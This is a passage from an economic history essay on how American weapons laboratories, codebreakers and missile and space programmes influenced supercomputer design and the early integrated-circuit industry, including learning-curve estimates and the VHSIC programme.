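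Stretch was the first computer with enough main memory to hold a two-dimensional weapons simulation. With it, Los Alamos designers could revise and retest weapons within a single series of atmospheric tests in 1962.

IBM later used many of Stretch's innovations in System/360, which it announced in 1964, and pipelining is now standard in ordinary processors. So Stretch failed as a product but had a large spillover. Because IBM sold it below cost, the company paid for much of the research itself. This is a case of crowding in, although IBM also went ahead because its managers were afraid of falling behind in transistors.

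### The 6600, the STAR-100 and the Cray-1

The Control Data 6600 of 1964 was the first supercomputer to succeed both technically and commercially. Its chief designer, Seymour Cray, had started his career at ERA, the former codebreakers' company. Cray ignored business users and concentrated on floating-point speed. The 6600 had only 64 instructions, compared with Stretch's 735, so there was room to give most of them their own fast circuits. Ten processing units could work at the same time, and ten small computers dealt with printers and card readers so that the central processor never had to.

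Cray's team first tried to make the machine fifteen to twenty times as fast as its predecessor with familiar components, and failed. A new silicon transistor from Fairchild Semiconductor came on the market just in time to save the project.

Developing the 6600 also threatened to use up Control Data's money. Livermore bought one about a year and a half before the machine even partly worked, and one of the laboratory's weapons designers used his contacts in Congress to help find the funds. MacKenzie considers the laboratory's role crucial, but his account relies on people from Livermore, who may have remembered their part as larger than it was. Control Data also had another profitable computer. Still, the 6600 is a fairly strong example of a weapons laboratory bringing an important commercial machine to market sooner.

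Livermore's next attempt went badly. In 1964 Daniel Slotnick offered to build the laboratory a computer called SOLOMON, in which about a thousand simple processors would perform the same operation on different data. The design suited mesh calculations well, and Livermore's specialists liked it. But the Atomic Energy Commission would only lease a finished machine, not pay to develop one, and Slotnick's employer, Westinghouse, would not risk its own money on those terms. Control Data accepted the terms and won the competition with the STAR-100.

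The STAR-100 was a vector computer, so a single instruction could process a long list of numbers. Its target speed was 100 million floating-point operations a second. Control Data's designers had no clearance to see real weapons codes, so Livermore declassified a fragment of one and used it as the contract's speed test. The fragment happened to contain no branches that depended on the data. The computer began operating in 1973. It beat the required speed on the test but successfully ran only twelve of Livermore's several hundred weapons codes. The staff concluded, "The STAR met our specifications, but not our expectations." Los Alamos refused to buy one.

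By then Cray had left to start his own company, Cray Research. In 1976 it raised $10 million by selling shares to the public before it had sold a single computer, so investors carried the early risk. Thirty years earlier, Eckert and Mauchly had struggled to keep their company going for lack of such funding. Cray Research lent its first machine, the Cray-1, to a demanding user, Los Alamos, free for six months, partly because government rules required a trial before purchase. The Cray-1 was also a vector computer, but it handled lists of up to 64 numbers at a time and ran a wide range of programs well.

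### How much the laboratories shaped the design

MacKenzie argues that the main effect of the two laboratories was to make computer designers put more weight on floating-point speed. Business customers cared little about it and codebreakers wanted other things. Weather forecasters, engineers and academic scientists did care, but could not spend as much. From 1969 Livermore also popularised the megaflop, a million floating-point operations a second, as the measure of a supercomputer. Its staff put together a set of sample calculations, the Livermore Loops, to test new machines, which gave manufacturers a reason to design for high scores on the Loops.

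He found much less influence on the details. Livermore persuaded Control Data to change how the 6600 treated zeros. Its staff also believe that their Monte Carlo work led Cray Research to add instructions that collect scattered numbers into a list and put them back. But Cray Research did not provide the hardware that Los Alamos requested to help find programming errors.

One reason is that the laboratories' two kinds of program favoured different designs, and another is that people inside the laboratories disagreed. *Purchasing Power* (Cameron, 2017) describes Los Alamos's choice of a new supercomputer in the mid-1960s as a contentious negotiation between computing experts and users with different ideas of what the laboratory needed, although the laboratory later portrayed it as a smooth change of supplier.

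The rest of the market was also growing. Los Alamos and Livermore together bought about ten of their preferred machine in each generation. In the 1980s, customers installed at least 147 Cray X-MPs, of which the two laboratories accounted for roughly 7 percent. Cray Research could no longer put the laboratories' needs ahead of everyone else's.

The laboratories may have held computing back in one respect. They had checked the approximations in their codes against real nuclear explosions. A radically different computer would need new algorithms, which the designers thought would need new nuclear tests. But the United States went from about 40 tests a year in the 1960s to never more than 20 a year after 1971. So the laboratories preferred improved versions of familiar machines to computers with hundreds or thousands of processors. MacKenzie suggests that the choice of the STAR-100 over Slotnick's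 SOLOMON may have kept his design out of mainstream supercomputing.

MacKenzie admits that these conclusions are judgements. He relied heavily on interviews with the laboratories' staff, and he was studying the design of computers, not their price. But his history does help limit how large the laboratories' effect could have been. Between the early 1950s and the mid-1970s, the fastest computers became about 100,000 times faster, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from faster components and the remaining 100 from better design. On a logarithmic scale, design therefore contributed about 40 percent of the growth. Even if the laboratories deserved credit for every improvement in design, which they do not, most of the growth would have come from components.

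### From Atlas to Harvest

During the Second World War, American codebreakers built advanced electronic machines, but most could do only one job. According to Colin Burke's NSA history, *It Wasn't All Magic*, one crisis after another kept the Navy's codebreakers from inventing the general-purpose computer. Sometimes a codebreaking problem disappeared before the machine to solve it was ready.

In 1946 the Navy's codebreaking unit sent an officer, James Pendergrass, to the Moore School lectures on computer design. He came back with a report and sample programs showing that one computer could handle many kinds of problems. The Navy then ordered a general-purpose machine, Atlas, from ERA. Because other military projects shared their work openly, ERA's engineers could borrow the logical plan of the Institute for Advanced Study machine and use reports from Whirlwind. They planned to use RCA's new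 memory tube, but it was not reliable enough, so they stored the data on a rotating magnetic drum. The NSA puts the cost of Atlas at nearly $1 million. ERA delivered it in December 1950, and it was fully operational within a week.

Snyder traces commercial products back to several of the codebreakers' machines:

| Machine | First delivered | Main contractor | Commercial relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
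| Atlas | 1950 | ERA | ERA 1101 |
| Atlas II | 1953 | ERA | ERA 1103 |
| Bogart | 1957 | ERA | Features of the Control Data 1604 and UNIVAC 490 |
| Solo | 1958 | Philco | Philco S-1000 |
| Harvest | 1962 | IBM | No direct copy; some influence on System/360 |

The links vary widely in importance. ERA built only one 1101, for its own office, but *Military Roots* counts twenty 1103s. The link from Bogart to the 1604 may have mattered more than either, since the 1604 established Control Data and paid for Cray to begin the 6600. Solo copied the logic of Atlas II in transistors. The NSA had hoped to put small computers of this kind in many of its offices, but Solo needed a year of repairs after delivery, and the agency never ordered the rest.

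Even a cancelled codebreaking machine contributed to commercial computing. In 1951 the codebreakers hired Raytheon to build Nomad, a machine for sorting huge quantities of data on magnetic tape, but cancelled it in 1954 after delays and cost overruns. Raytheon offered a similar design commercially and took it into a joint venture that became Honeywell's computer business. Several of the engineers left to found Computer Control Corporation, which sold ready-made circuit cards based partly on Nomad.

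Snyder helped to develop some of the computers and supervised Harvest, so he had reason to look favourably on these projects. His evidence for direct copies like the 1103 is good, but he gives much less support for his claims of broader influence.

Harvest shows most clearly how far the codebreakers' needs differed from those of the bomb designers. In 1955 IBM offered the NSA a Stretch computer for $3.5 million. The agency thought this a bargain but turned it down, because the memory and tape units were not ready and the design did not suit its work. It paid IBM for more research, and in 1958 signed a contract for Harvest, a Stretch with a large extension for non-arithmetic processing. NSA specialists expected it to do most jobs 100 to 200 times as fast as their existing equipment. Harvest also had what Snyder calls the first completely automated tape library. It ran from 1962 to 1976 and,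 by Snyder's account, did work that no other computer could have done. But IBM never built another or planned a commercial version, so the part of the design most useful to codebreakers had no other customers.

### Project Lightning

In July 1956, the story goes, NSA planners were complaining at a cocktail party that their computers could never keep up with demand. The agency's director, Lieutenant General Ralph Canine, lost patience and said, "Build me a thousand megacycle machine! I'll get the money!" Within days the NSA started Project Lightning, with a budget of $25 million over five years. That was $5 million a year, between a quarter and a third of what the whole government spent on computer research in 1950.

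Taken literally, a thousand megacycles means a billion pulses a second. The planners settled on a broader goal, a system that could run codebreaking tests a thousand times as fast as existing equipment through faster circuits, better logic and other improvements. Most of the research went into the circuits. Eight main contractors each took a different approach, including magnetic films and switches that work only at very low temperatures.

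Lightning led to more than 160 journal articles, 320 patent applications and 71 university theses. It produced a faster diode (a one-way electrical valve) that Harvest's memory needed. The fast memory in UNIVAC's 1107 computer, first delivered in 1962, used magnetic-film technology of the kind Lightning had supported. Snyder is sure that the project also pushed companies to speed up their own research, but gives no figures.

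He acknowledges that most later commercial computers relied on transistors and integrated circuits, which were easier to mass-produce. Ordinary computers reached Canine's speed about four decades later. In the data for Nordhaus (2007), *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the median speed was 182 million cycles a second for machines of the 1990s and 1.8 billion for those of 2000 to 2006. Lightning trained many researchers and supplied some useful parts, but silicon overtook most of the technologies it backed, and it is hard to see any lasting effect on the growth rate.

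### Simulation after nuclear testing

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. The weapons laboratories still had to judge whether ageing bombs would work, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says advanced supercomputers were a prominent part of the plan for doing this. In the mid-1990s the government began paying for a series of much larger machines under the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI).

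The timing was fortunate because, according to The Next Platform's *Nuclear Weapons Drove Supercomputing, And May Now Drive It Into The Clouds*, supercomputing was just then moving from vector machines to systems with large numbers of microprocessors, which offered about ten times the performance and much better value. The laboratories had not created the technology behind those processors. As MacKenzie explains, manufacturers had used it in the 1960s mainly for calculators and digital watches, because it seemed too slow for large computers. It improved as the market for small computers grew. By about 1990 Intel sold a single chip, the i860, with a claimed floating-point speed close to that of the original Cray-1.

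The laboratories changed how they bought computers as a result. In Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *50 Years of Computation* (2002), a staff member says that sheer capability had been the motive "since day one", but that the laboratory had also begun to consider price-performance. Up to the Cray machines, it had depended on a single supplier for the capability it needed.

The new systems made three-dimensional simulation practical. Livermore's model of a weapon's primary, the first stage of a hydrogen bomb, ran for 492 hours on 1,000 processors of ASCI Blue Pacific, or nearly half a million processor-hours. In the late 1980s, Los Alamos had needed about 1,000 hours of Cray processor time to design an entire weapon. Livermore simulated the second stage on ASCI White in spring 2001, and later that year the two laboratories used the same machine to simulate both stages together.

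IBM built Blue Pacific and White from processors that it also sold in commercial machines. It built Livermore's Blue Gene/L, the fastest computer in the world in 2006, from 131,072 small processors based on a design for embedded devices such as network equipment. Livermore's El Capitan, which went into service in 2025 and can do more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) floating-point operations a second, uses AMD chips that each combine an ordinary processor with a graphics processor. AMD sells closely related chips to companies that run artificial intelligence. In October 2025 Los Alamos chose Nvidia processors for its next weapons computer, Mission. Defence research contributed to early graphics processors, but commercial customers now buy far more of them than the weapons laboratories do.

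### Did these purchases make ordinary computing cheaper?

Supercomputers have been an expensive way to do calculations. Nordhaus gives the example of Blue Horizon, a stock IBM supercomputer that had a list price of $50 million in 2002 and performed 1,700 billion floating-point operations a second. That comes to about $30,000 per billion operations a second, roughly 34 times the price of the same speed on a 2004 Dell personal computer.

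The two machines are two years apart, which exaggerates the difference. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of computing fell at a logarithmic rate of 57.5 percent a year from 1990 to 2002. At that rate, costs fall by a factor of about 3.2 in two years, so the gap between machines from the same year was probably closer to elevenfold. Part of the extra money paid for fast connections between processors, which a simulation needs and separate personal computers would lack.

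Nordhaus also tracked the speed of the world's fastest computer from June 1993 to November 2006. It grew by 87 percent a year, a logarithmic rate of 63 percent, which is only slightly higher than the rate at which ordinary computing was getting cheaper. Falling prices for ordinary components could therefore explain most of the growth, and laboratories could have achieved the rest by buying bigger machines. Nordhaus adds that manufacturers had probably tuned the largest systems to the speed test. None of this suggests that the weapons laboratories were driving progress in the rest of the market in those years.

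The learning curve supports the same conclusion for the earlier period. IBM sold eight Stretches but more than twelve thousand of its small 1401 business computers, which it began shipping at about the same time. A Stretch contained many more components than a 1401, so comparing the number of machines overstates the difference in manufacturing experience. Even so, orders for a handful of supercomputers cannot have moved the industry very far down the curve.

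The better argument that this work affected ordinary prices is that methods from supercomputers later reached cheap machines, most clearly pipelining but also design software. In the 1970s Livermore tried to build a family of supercomputers, the S-1, which never met its goals. To finish the first version quickly, two graduate students, Thomas McWilliams and Curtis Widdoes, wrote a program that automated much of the logic design. They left to sell it through a new company, Valid Logic Systems, which was worth $150 million by 1984. Such a tool reduces the work of designing any computer, including a cheap one. But Livermore was not the only source of such software. According to Snyder, the codebreakers' Bogart project used automated design two decades earlier.

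## Did missile and space orders create the market for integrated circuits?

The fastest computers owed most of their growth in speed to better components, so military money could have done more for computing through components than through the design of supercomputers. The transistor, which replaced the vacuum tube, is a small piece of a semiconductor such as germanium or silicon. It can switch or amplify a current without a tube's glass bulb and hot filament.

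Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of AT&T, invented the transistor in late 1947 without direct military funding. Its research director, Mervin Kelly, had decided before the war that telephone exchanges would eventually need electronic switches in place of mechanical relays, and the telephone network was large enough to justify the research. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, a RAND paper on the government's role in microelectronics, notes that historians have found no evidence that the prospect of military sales contributed much to the invention.

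The military had funded closely related work, though. Bell's researchers built on wartime radar work with germanium, and their closest rivals, at Purdue University, had a contract with the Army Signal Corps. In June 1948, after a private demonstration of the transistor to senior military researchers, William Shockley of Bell asked one of them whether Purdue had already found the same effect and the Army had classified it. Purdue had not found it, but was probably only six months behind, according to the account that Mowery quotes. If so, without Bell, a laboratory with Army funding would have produced the transistor almost as soon.

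Early transistors were unreliable and hard to make, and the armed forces did much to help manufacturers overcome these problems. By 1953 the Defense Department was funding pilot production lines at AT&T, General Electric, Raytheon, Sylvania and RCA. In 1956 the Signal Corps committed another $14 million to improving production at twelve firms. It paid for the engineering, while the firms paid for equipment and factory space.

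The armed forces also helped to spread Bell's knowledge of transistors. Of the 301 people at Bell's 1951 symposium on the transistor, 121 came from the military, and the government paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. But AT&T also had its own reason to share the technology, because the Justice Department had filed an antitrust suit against it in 1949. Under the 1956 settlement, the company licensed its semiconductor patents to anyone at nominal rates.

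Military buyers would pay a lot for better parts. A 1952 study found that 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working properly because of trouble with vacuum tubes. In the middle and late 1950s, the armed forces paid roughly twice as much per semiconductor device as private customers.

Military buyers' most important choice was probably silicon. Silicon transistors work over a wider range of temperatures than germanium ones, which mattered in missiles and radar. In 1954, when Texas Instruments began selling them, a silicon transistor cost $23.95 and a germanium one cost $3.56, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. The military bought silicon anyway, and supported it for more than a decade before production of silicon devices overtook germanium in 1966. Silicon also turned out to form an excellent insulating layer of oxide, which made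 it the better material for integrated circuits. That was a lucky spillover, since nobody was paying for it in 1954.

### The military's own miniature circuits

By the late 1950s, the number of parts in military electronics had become a problem. The B-58 bomber carried about twelve times as many active electronic components as the wartime B-17. A system with thousands of parts failed often even if each transistor was reliable, and many of the failures were in the connections between parts.

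Each of the armed services had its own solution. The Navy spent about $5 million between 1950 and 1953 on Tinkertoy, a mechanised production line that stacked small parts in tiers, joined them with upright wires and put a vacuum tube on top. It worked, but new methods of making transistors had overtaken it by the time the project ended. The Army then spent $26 million on the Micromodule between 1957 and 1963, mainly at RCA. The Micromodule replaced the tube with a transistor but still stacked separate parts, so it kept most of the connections. Army and Navy researchers also tried thin films, depositing resistors, capacitors and wiring on a flat base, but they had to make the transistors separately and attach them.

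The Air Force thought none of this would make equipment reliable enough. It wanted "molecular electronics", in which one block of material would do the work of a whole circuit, with no part that matched an ordinary resistor or transistor. Westinghouse began work on it in April 1959. Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a report from about 1965, admits that scientists and the Defense Department's own advisory group had criticised the plan for relying on abstract requirements instead of established science.

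By then, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments had built a circuit that fitted none of these programmes. In September 1958 he demonstrated a single bar of germanium in which different areas, joined by fine gold wires, acted as the transistor, resistors and capacitor. He had little or no government money for the work, but the company knew the armed forces wanted something like it. Mowery compares the prospect of large military orders to a prize that led Texas Instruments to invest its own money. After the demonstration, the Air Force gave the company $1.15 million to design and make silicon circuits, and later paid for the development of production methods.

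Kilby's gold wires were a serious obstacle to mass production because somebody had to attach them by hand. In 1959, Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor found a way to replace them. His colleague Jean Hoerni had started leaving a layer of silicon dioxide on the surface of transistors to protect them. The oxide is also an insulator, so Noyce proposed laying metal tracks on top of it that touched the silicon only where the circuit needed a connection. A manufacturer could then form the wiring of many circuits at once. Fairchild had its first working version in May 1960 and announced a commercial product, Micrologic, in March 1961.

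The Air Force report attributes the integrated circuit largely to the service's own "imaginative planning and aggressive management", but the Air Force was describing its own achievements. The report acknowledges that Fairchild developed its circuits without government support, although it adds that the pace of government and industry work spurred the company on. Brock argues more broadly, in *An Existential Entrepreneur*, that the American military acted as an entrepreneur. It paid for research and manufacturing methods, then created a market by acting as a "price-insensitive customer" for the results. The evidence for the military's role as a customer is much better than for its role as a funder. Slomovic cites a 1977 MIT study that found almost none of the major innovations in semiconductors came directly from defence-sponsored projects.

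One problem was that the research money went mostly to older companies. In 1959 Western Electric (AT&T's manufacturing arm) and eight established makers of vacuum tubes received 78 percent of the government's semiconductor research funding but had only 37 percent of sales. Newer firms made 69 percent of the sales to the military. *Defense Procurement Funding to Business Enterprises* (Ran, 2007) takes these figures from a study by Mowery and Richard Nelson, who also suspected that the failed miniaturisation programmes had helped put RCA and Westinghouse behind. Westinghouse never made a profit on integrated circuits and had stopped producing them by the time the German trade magazine Elektronik (1970) reviewed the industry.

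Even so, the failed programmes may have been useful. Every company in the business learned from these four expensive attempts to shrink electronics that somebody would pay for a method that worked.

### Why missiles and spacecraft could use expensive chips

The first integrated circuits were poor products by ordinary standards. They were fairly slow, and each cost many times as much as the handful of components it replaced. IBM, which in 1960 was the biggest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, decided not to use them in its System/360 computers.

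In 1962 the Air Force wanted a Minuteman missile with a longer range but no loss of payload or reliability. It could either develop a new propulsion system, at great expense, or make the guidance electronics lighter. Integrated circuits cost several times as much as separate transistors, but using them to save weight was still cheaper than developing a new propulsion system.

Autonetics, the guidance system contractor, compared thin films, Micromodules and integrated circuits, and chose integrated circuits for what became Minuteman II. That autumn it hired Texas Instruments to design a set of custom circuits. The Computer History Museum's timeline entry *1962* gives the number as 22, but the museum's catalogue record for a surviving set of the chips gives 13. Westinghouse and Clevite designed other circuits.

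The Apollo spacecraft had similar constraints and even less room. NASA had hired the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory to build a guidance computer that would fit into two cubic feet. In 1962 the first working version, built without integrated circuits, filled six refrigerator-sized cabinets.

*Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019) describes how the Navy had paid $1,000 each for 64 of Kilby's circuits so that Eldon Hall, who led the computer's design, could try them in the guidance system of its Polaris missile. Texas Instruments made them by hand and delivered them in 1962, too late to use. Early that year Hall sent an engineer to buy some of Fairchild's circuits and "see if they are real". Fairchild delivered 100 within days, at $43.50 each. They made the computer two and a half times as fast and much smaller. NASA approved the change over the objections of rival computer makers,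 who pointed out that nobody had shown the chips to be reliable.

Hall dealt with that objection partly by building the computer's logic from a single type of circuit, the NOR gate, whose output is on only when all its inputs are off. Engineers can build any logical function out of NOR gates, though they may need more gates than if they mixed types. With only one type to test, the laboratory could collect failure statistics on very large numbers of them. Making one simple design repeatedly also gave the manufacturers a good way to learn how to produce it.

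Chip manufacturers had a lot to learn. Manufacturers make many chips at a time on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and the yield is the share of chips that work. Processing a wafer costs about the same however many of its chips work, so doubling the yield nearly halves the cost of each good chip, before testing and packaging. In 1963 Fairchild could not keep up with Apollo's orders. Its process included a long spell in a very hot furnace, which damaged the silicon. Ed Porter, a technician still studying for his engineering degree, suggested growing special layers of silicon on the wafer instead, a method called epitaxy. Yields rose more than 25-fold.

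This is an example of a learning curve in practice, and it shows why the curve is hard to interpret. Apollo's orders made it urgent to raise the low yields, but engineers had recently developed epitaxy for ordinary transistors, and Fairchild might have tried it soon even without those orders.

### How the know-how reached other firms

The military could lose its supply of a chip needed for a weapon if the only company making it had production problems or went out of business. It therefore required a second source, another American manufacturer that could make an identical part. The first company had to share its design and enough about its process for the copy to behave in the same way.

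Chip companies had good reasons to teach competitors how to make their newest products, which most firms would not do. A new company with a promising chip could reassure customers by getting a large firm to make it too. Another could earn money by making someone else's chip until it had products of its own. The armed forces also made progress payments before delivery, so a small supplier did not have to finance a whole contract itself.

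Hall did something similar for Apollo in late 1962, when he ordered Fairchild's circuit from Motorola, Signetics, Texas Instruments, Transitron and Westinghouse as well as from Fairchild itself. Only Transitron delivered on time. Having the design was not enough, because making the chips took skills that most of these companies were still learning, at NASA's expense.

The military's willingness to buy from newcomers also mattered. The American armed forces gave large contracts to companies such as Texas Instruments that had only recently started making semiconductors, while European defence ministries gave most of their research and procurement money to established suppliers. Mowery argues that easy entry and the sharing of methods led American firms to try many different approaches while nobody knew which would succeed, and that competition then quickly eliminated the bad ones. He credits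 AT&T's antitrust settlement as well as defence policy.

Chips and methods also moved directly into civilian products. According to the Air Force, the first commercial product with an integrated circuit was a Zenith hearing aid, whose chip came out of work for a NASA satellite. Hearing aids, like missiles, have very little room for parts, and their buyers will pay extra for smaller ones. The first commercial computer with integrated circuits, the SDS 92 from the start-up Scientific Data Systems, followed in 1964. IBM did not ship a computer with integrated circuits until 1969.

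The big suppliers soon found better customers than Apollo. Burroughs alone planned to buy 20 million circuits from Fairchild for a line of business computers. The redesigned Apollo computer needed about 800,000 in all, and the leading firms were reluctant to give up scarce factory space to such a demanding buyer. Most of the order went to Philco, which had obtained Fairchild's technology through a cross-licensing agreement in 1964 and wanted to re-establish itself in semiconductors.

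### What the government bought

Slomovic reprints the economist John Tilton's series for total and government purchases of integrated circuits. Tilton estimated the government figures for the first three years. Commercial sales are total purchases minus government purchases, and the last two columns show cumulative sales since 1962. Amounts are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

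| Year | Total sales | Government purchases | Government share | All sales to date | Commercial sales to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 20 | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 61 | 7 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 140 | 29 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 288 | 99 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 516 | 229 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 828 | 426 |

Missile and space orders made up nearly the whole market for integrated circuits in its first three years. The government kept buying more every year after that, and its share fell only because commercial sales grew faster.

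Prices fell steeply at the same time. A 1965 *Electronics World* article, reprinted in RF Cafe's *Integrated Circuit Industry*, put the average price of an integrated circuit at $20 in 1963 and forecast that it would reach $1 by 1970. The Air Force report gives sales of about two million circuits in 1964 and forecasts eight million for 1965 and 27 million for 1966. Dividing the dollar sales by these quantities gives average prices of roughly $20, $10 and $5.50, though the last two depend on the forecasts being accurate.

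The government share is uncertain too. Another series, which Mowery reproduces, has the same total for 1965 but puts the government's share at 55 percent instead of 72. Tilton's government figures cover NASA, the Atomic Energy Commission, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Aviation Agency as well as defence, and they do not show how much each bought.

Apollo probably played a smaller part than its reputation suggests. Laws writes that the project consumed 60 percent of American production of integrated circuits in 1963, which is hard to reconcile with the sales figures. The first generation of Apollo computers used nearly 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, so the circuits cost at most $6 million. Even if all of them had been delivered in 1963, they would have made up only 38 percent of that year's sales. The government spent $54 million on integrated circuits by the end of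 1964, and most of that must have gone to other projects. By 1965 Minuteman II was the largest single user.

### How long would commercial buyers have taken?

The sales figures can be used to estimate roughly how much government orders sped up the industry's development. Because the learning curve depends on cumulative output, the estimate requires the date when commercial sales alone would have brought cumulative output to the level it reached with government orders.

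By the end of 1965 the industry had sold $140 million worth of integrated circuits, including $29 million worth to commercial customers. Cumulative commercial sales reached $99 million by the end of 1966 and grew by another $130 million during 1967, passing $140 million in the spring. Without government purchases, the industry would have taken about 1.3 years longer to reach the experience it had at the end of 1965.

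The same figures show what the missing experience would have done to costs. Tilton found that the cost of early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. Taking 25 percent:

doublings lost = log₂(140 / 29) ≈ 2.27

cost without government orders / actual cost = 0.75^(−2.27) ≈ 1.9

Integrated circuits would have cost about 1.9 times as much to make at the end of 1965. Tilton's lower and upper rates give 1.7 and 2.2 times. Replacing the 72 percent share for 1965 with the rival 55 percent gives a delay of about 1.2 years and a cost 1.6 times as high, so the disagreement over the share matters less than it first seems.

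Measuring purchases in dollars rather than circuits overstates the delay. A dollar bought about twice as many circuits in 1966 as in 1965, so commercial buyers caught up faster in the number of circuits bought than in spending. Using the Air Force's unit figures and a price of $20 for 1963, they would have reached the industry's 1965 total around the end of August 1966, a delay of eight months. The cost at the end of 1965 would still have been about 1.8 times as high. This calculation assumes that everyone paid the same price. If the government paid more, as it did for transistors in the 1950s, its share of the circuits was smaller than its share of the spending, and the delay would be even shorter.

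The calculation probably has a bigger error in the opposite direction, because it holds commercial orders at their actual level. Companies placed those orders because prices had fallen, partly as a result of government purchases. A computer maker that found integrated circuits just worth using in 1965 would not have bought them at nearly twice the price. Fewer orders would have meant less experience, and so even higher costs the following year. If commercial customers had bought half as much throughout, for example, their purchases would not have reached $140 million until spring 1968, a delay of about 2.3 years in the dollar version.

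The calculation also doesn't account for what customers learned about reliability from Minuteman II and Apollo, or for companies that entered the business because they expected military orders. But it removes NASA's purchases as well as the Pentagon's. Leaving NASA's in would isolate the effect of defence and shorten the delay. A delay of one to three years seems reasonable, but the upper end is a guess.

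The estimated advantage from government orders also shrinks over time. With commercial orders held fixed, costs without the government would have been about 2.5 times the actual level at the end of 1964, 1.9 times at the end of 1965 and 1.3 times at the end of 1968. The gap narrowed because, by the end of 1968, commercial customers had bought more than half of all the integrated circuits ever sold, measured in dollars. On these assumptions, government orders gave the industry a large early lead but did not make costs fall permanently faster.

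## What did defence money do once commercial buyers dominated?

The American government bought $258 million worth of semiconductor devices in 1960 and $536 million worth in 1977, but its share of the market fell from 48 to 12 percent because total sales rose from $542 million to almost $4.6 billion. Slomovic reprints these figures, which include NASA's purchases and are not adjusted for inflation.

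With so many other customers, chipmakers became less willing to work for the armed forces. A military chip had to survive extreme temperatures and sometimes radiation, and pass special reliability checks. The manufacturer also had to keep supplying the same part for as long as the weapon stayed in service, long after commercial customers had moved on to newer chips.

Military electronics fell behind commercial electronics. A weapon took about ten years to develop, and most chips went through military qualification, on small production lines, only after they had qualified for the commercial market. *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990), the VHSIC Program Office's final report on a Pentagon programme to close the gap, puts the delay by 1980 at ten years or more for many systems. If the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, a chip ten years behind has about a thirtieth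 as many components as a current one. According to Mowery, spillovers had reversed direction, and military users now borrowed from civilian technology.

### The Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme

The Defense Department started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme in 1980 to get military chips as advanced as commercial ones. The first generation would have features 1.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide and run at 25 million cycles a second. The second would have 0.5-micron features and run at 100 million. The department also combined density and speed in a single measure:

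functional throughput rate = logic gates per square centimetre × cycles per second.

The targets were 5 × 10¹¹ for the first generation and 10¹³ for the second, a twentyfold improvement. Higher speed would contribute a factor of four, and packing 100,000 gates into each square centimetre instead of 20,000 would contribute the other factor of five.

According to Mowery, the Defense Department planned to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years on the VHSIC programme. It took ten years, and the VHSIC office gives its final cost as about $918 million. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined the programme when it was about half finished. GAO (1985) found that the six main contractors had produced only about half of their 29 planned chip types by December 1984, mostly in small quantities. Only one had demonstrated a working subsystem by the deadline. Initial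 yield estimates were below 2 percent.

By then the department had expanded the programme, adding $192 million to improve yields and manufacturing and $148 million to help the designers of 38 military systems try out the chips. It expected the cost of a chip to fall from about $5,000 to $500 by 1987 with these subsidies, and to $1,500 without them. On that forecast, the contractors' normal progress would have cut the cost by more than a factor of three, and the subsidies by another factor of three. GAO was not sure the forecast would hold, because the demand it depended on had not appeared.

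The VHSIC office considered the programme a success. Its contractors made prototypes with 1.25-micron and 0.5-micron features before equivalent commercial chips were due to go into production, but prototypes are much easier to make than products. The most ambitious chip, made by Motorola and the defence company TRW, had more than 4 million transistors. According to the office's chronology, it ran at 12 million cycles a second in December 1989, against a goal of 100 million for that generation.

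Mowery concludes that the VHSIC programme failed to meet its objectives, and the slow uptake supports him. Slomovic found that only one military system, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving new circuit cards with VHSIC chips in 1988. Managers of weapons programmes did not want to risk their schedules on expensive, untried parts. By 1990 the VHSIC office could cite more than forty programmes designing the technology into future equipment, but much of that equipment was still years from service. By then Intel, which had refused to take part from the beginning, had introduced the 80486, a commercial processor with more than a million transistors.

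Leonard Weisberg estimated that the programme brought advanced military chips forward by three to five years. He had helped start it at the Pentagon and later became a vice president at Honeywell, one of the contractors. Even if he was right, this was a one-time gain for military chips, which by then made up about 7 percent of the market. We can infer little from his estimate about how fast ordinary computing improved.

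Weisberg also thought that the contractors had invested at least twice as much of their own money as the government paid them, which would be a strong case of crowding in. He gives about $300 million for Honeywell alone, but Slomovic, writing two years earlier, gives about the same amount for the contractors as a group. These estimates differ too much to be strong evidence, and companies would have spent some of the money on better chips anyway.

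The department also made it hard for the technology to spread. In the 1940s the Army had let anyone copy the design of EDVAC. With VHSIC, the department feared that commercial sales would help the Soviet Union, so it restricted both the chips and the methods for making them. It wanted contractors to share what they had learned with other defence suppliers but not to use it freely in civilian products. The contractors wanted the opposite, because civilian markets were much larger and their defence rivals were the companies they least wanted to help. IBM combined its VHSIC work with proprietary technology that the government could not force it to share.

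There was also less technology to spread to commercial markets than the size of the budget suggests. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*, five of the six contractors had produced chips specialised for military uses, and only one had a chip flexible enough for widespread commercial use.

The most useful product was the VHSIC Hardware Description Language (VHDL), which engineers use to describe in text what a circuit does and how its parts connect. A computer can then simulate the circuit before anyone manufactures it, and another company can use the description to make a replacement years later. The Pentagon lifted its export controls on information about VHDL in 1984. According to IEEE's *Very high speed integrated circuits*, the language became an industry standard in 1987 and commercial designers adopted it widely.

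Larry Sumney, the first director of the VHSIC office, recalled that chip design cost $100 to $200 per gate in 1980 and, for some designs, less than $1 by 1990. He credited the programme with a significant part of the improvement. Commercial software companies were working on the same problem. In the mid-1980s one of them, Gateway Design Automation, developed Verilog, a rival to VHSIC's design language, so the industry would probably have had such a language without VHSIC.

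### DARPA's chip-design programme

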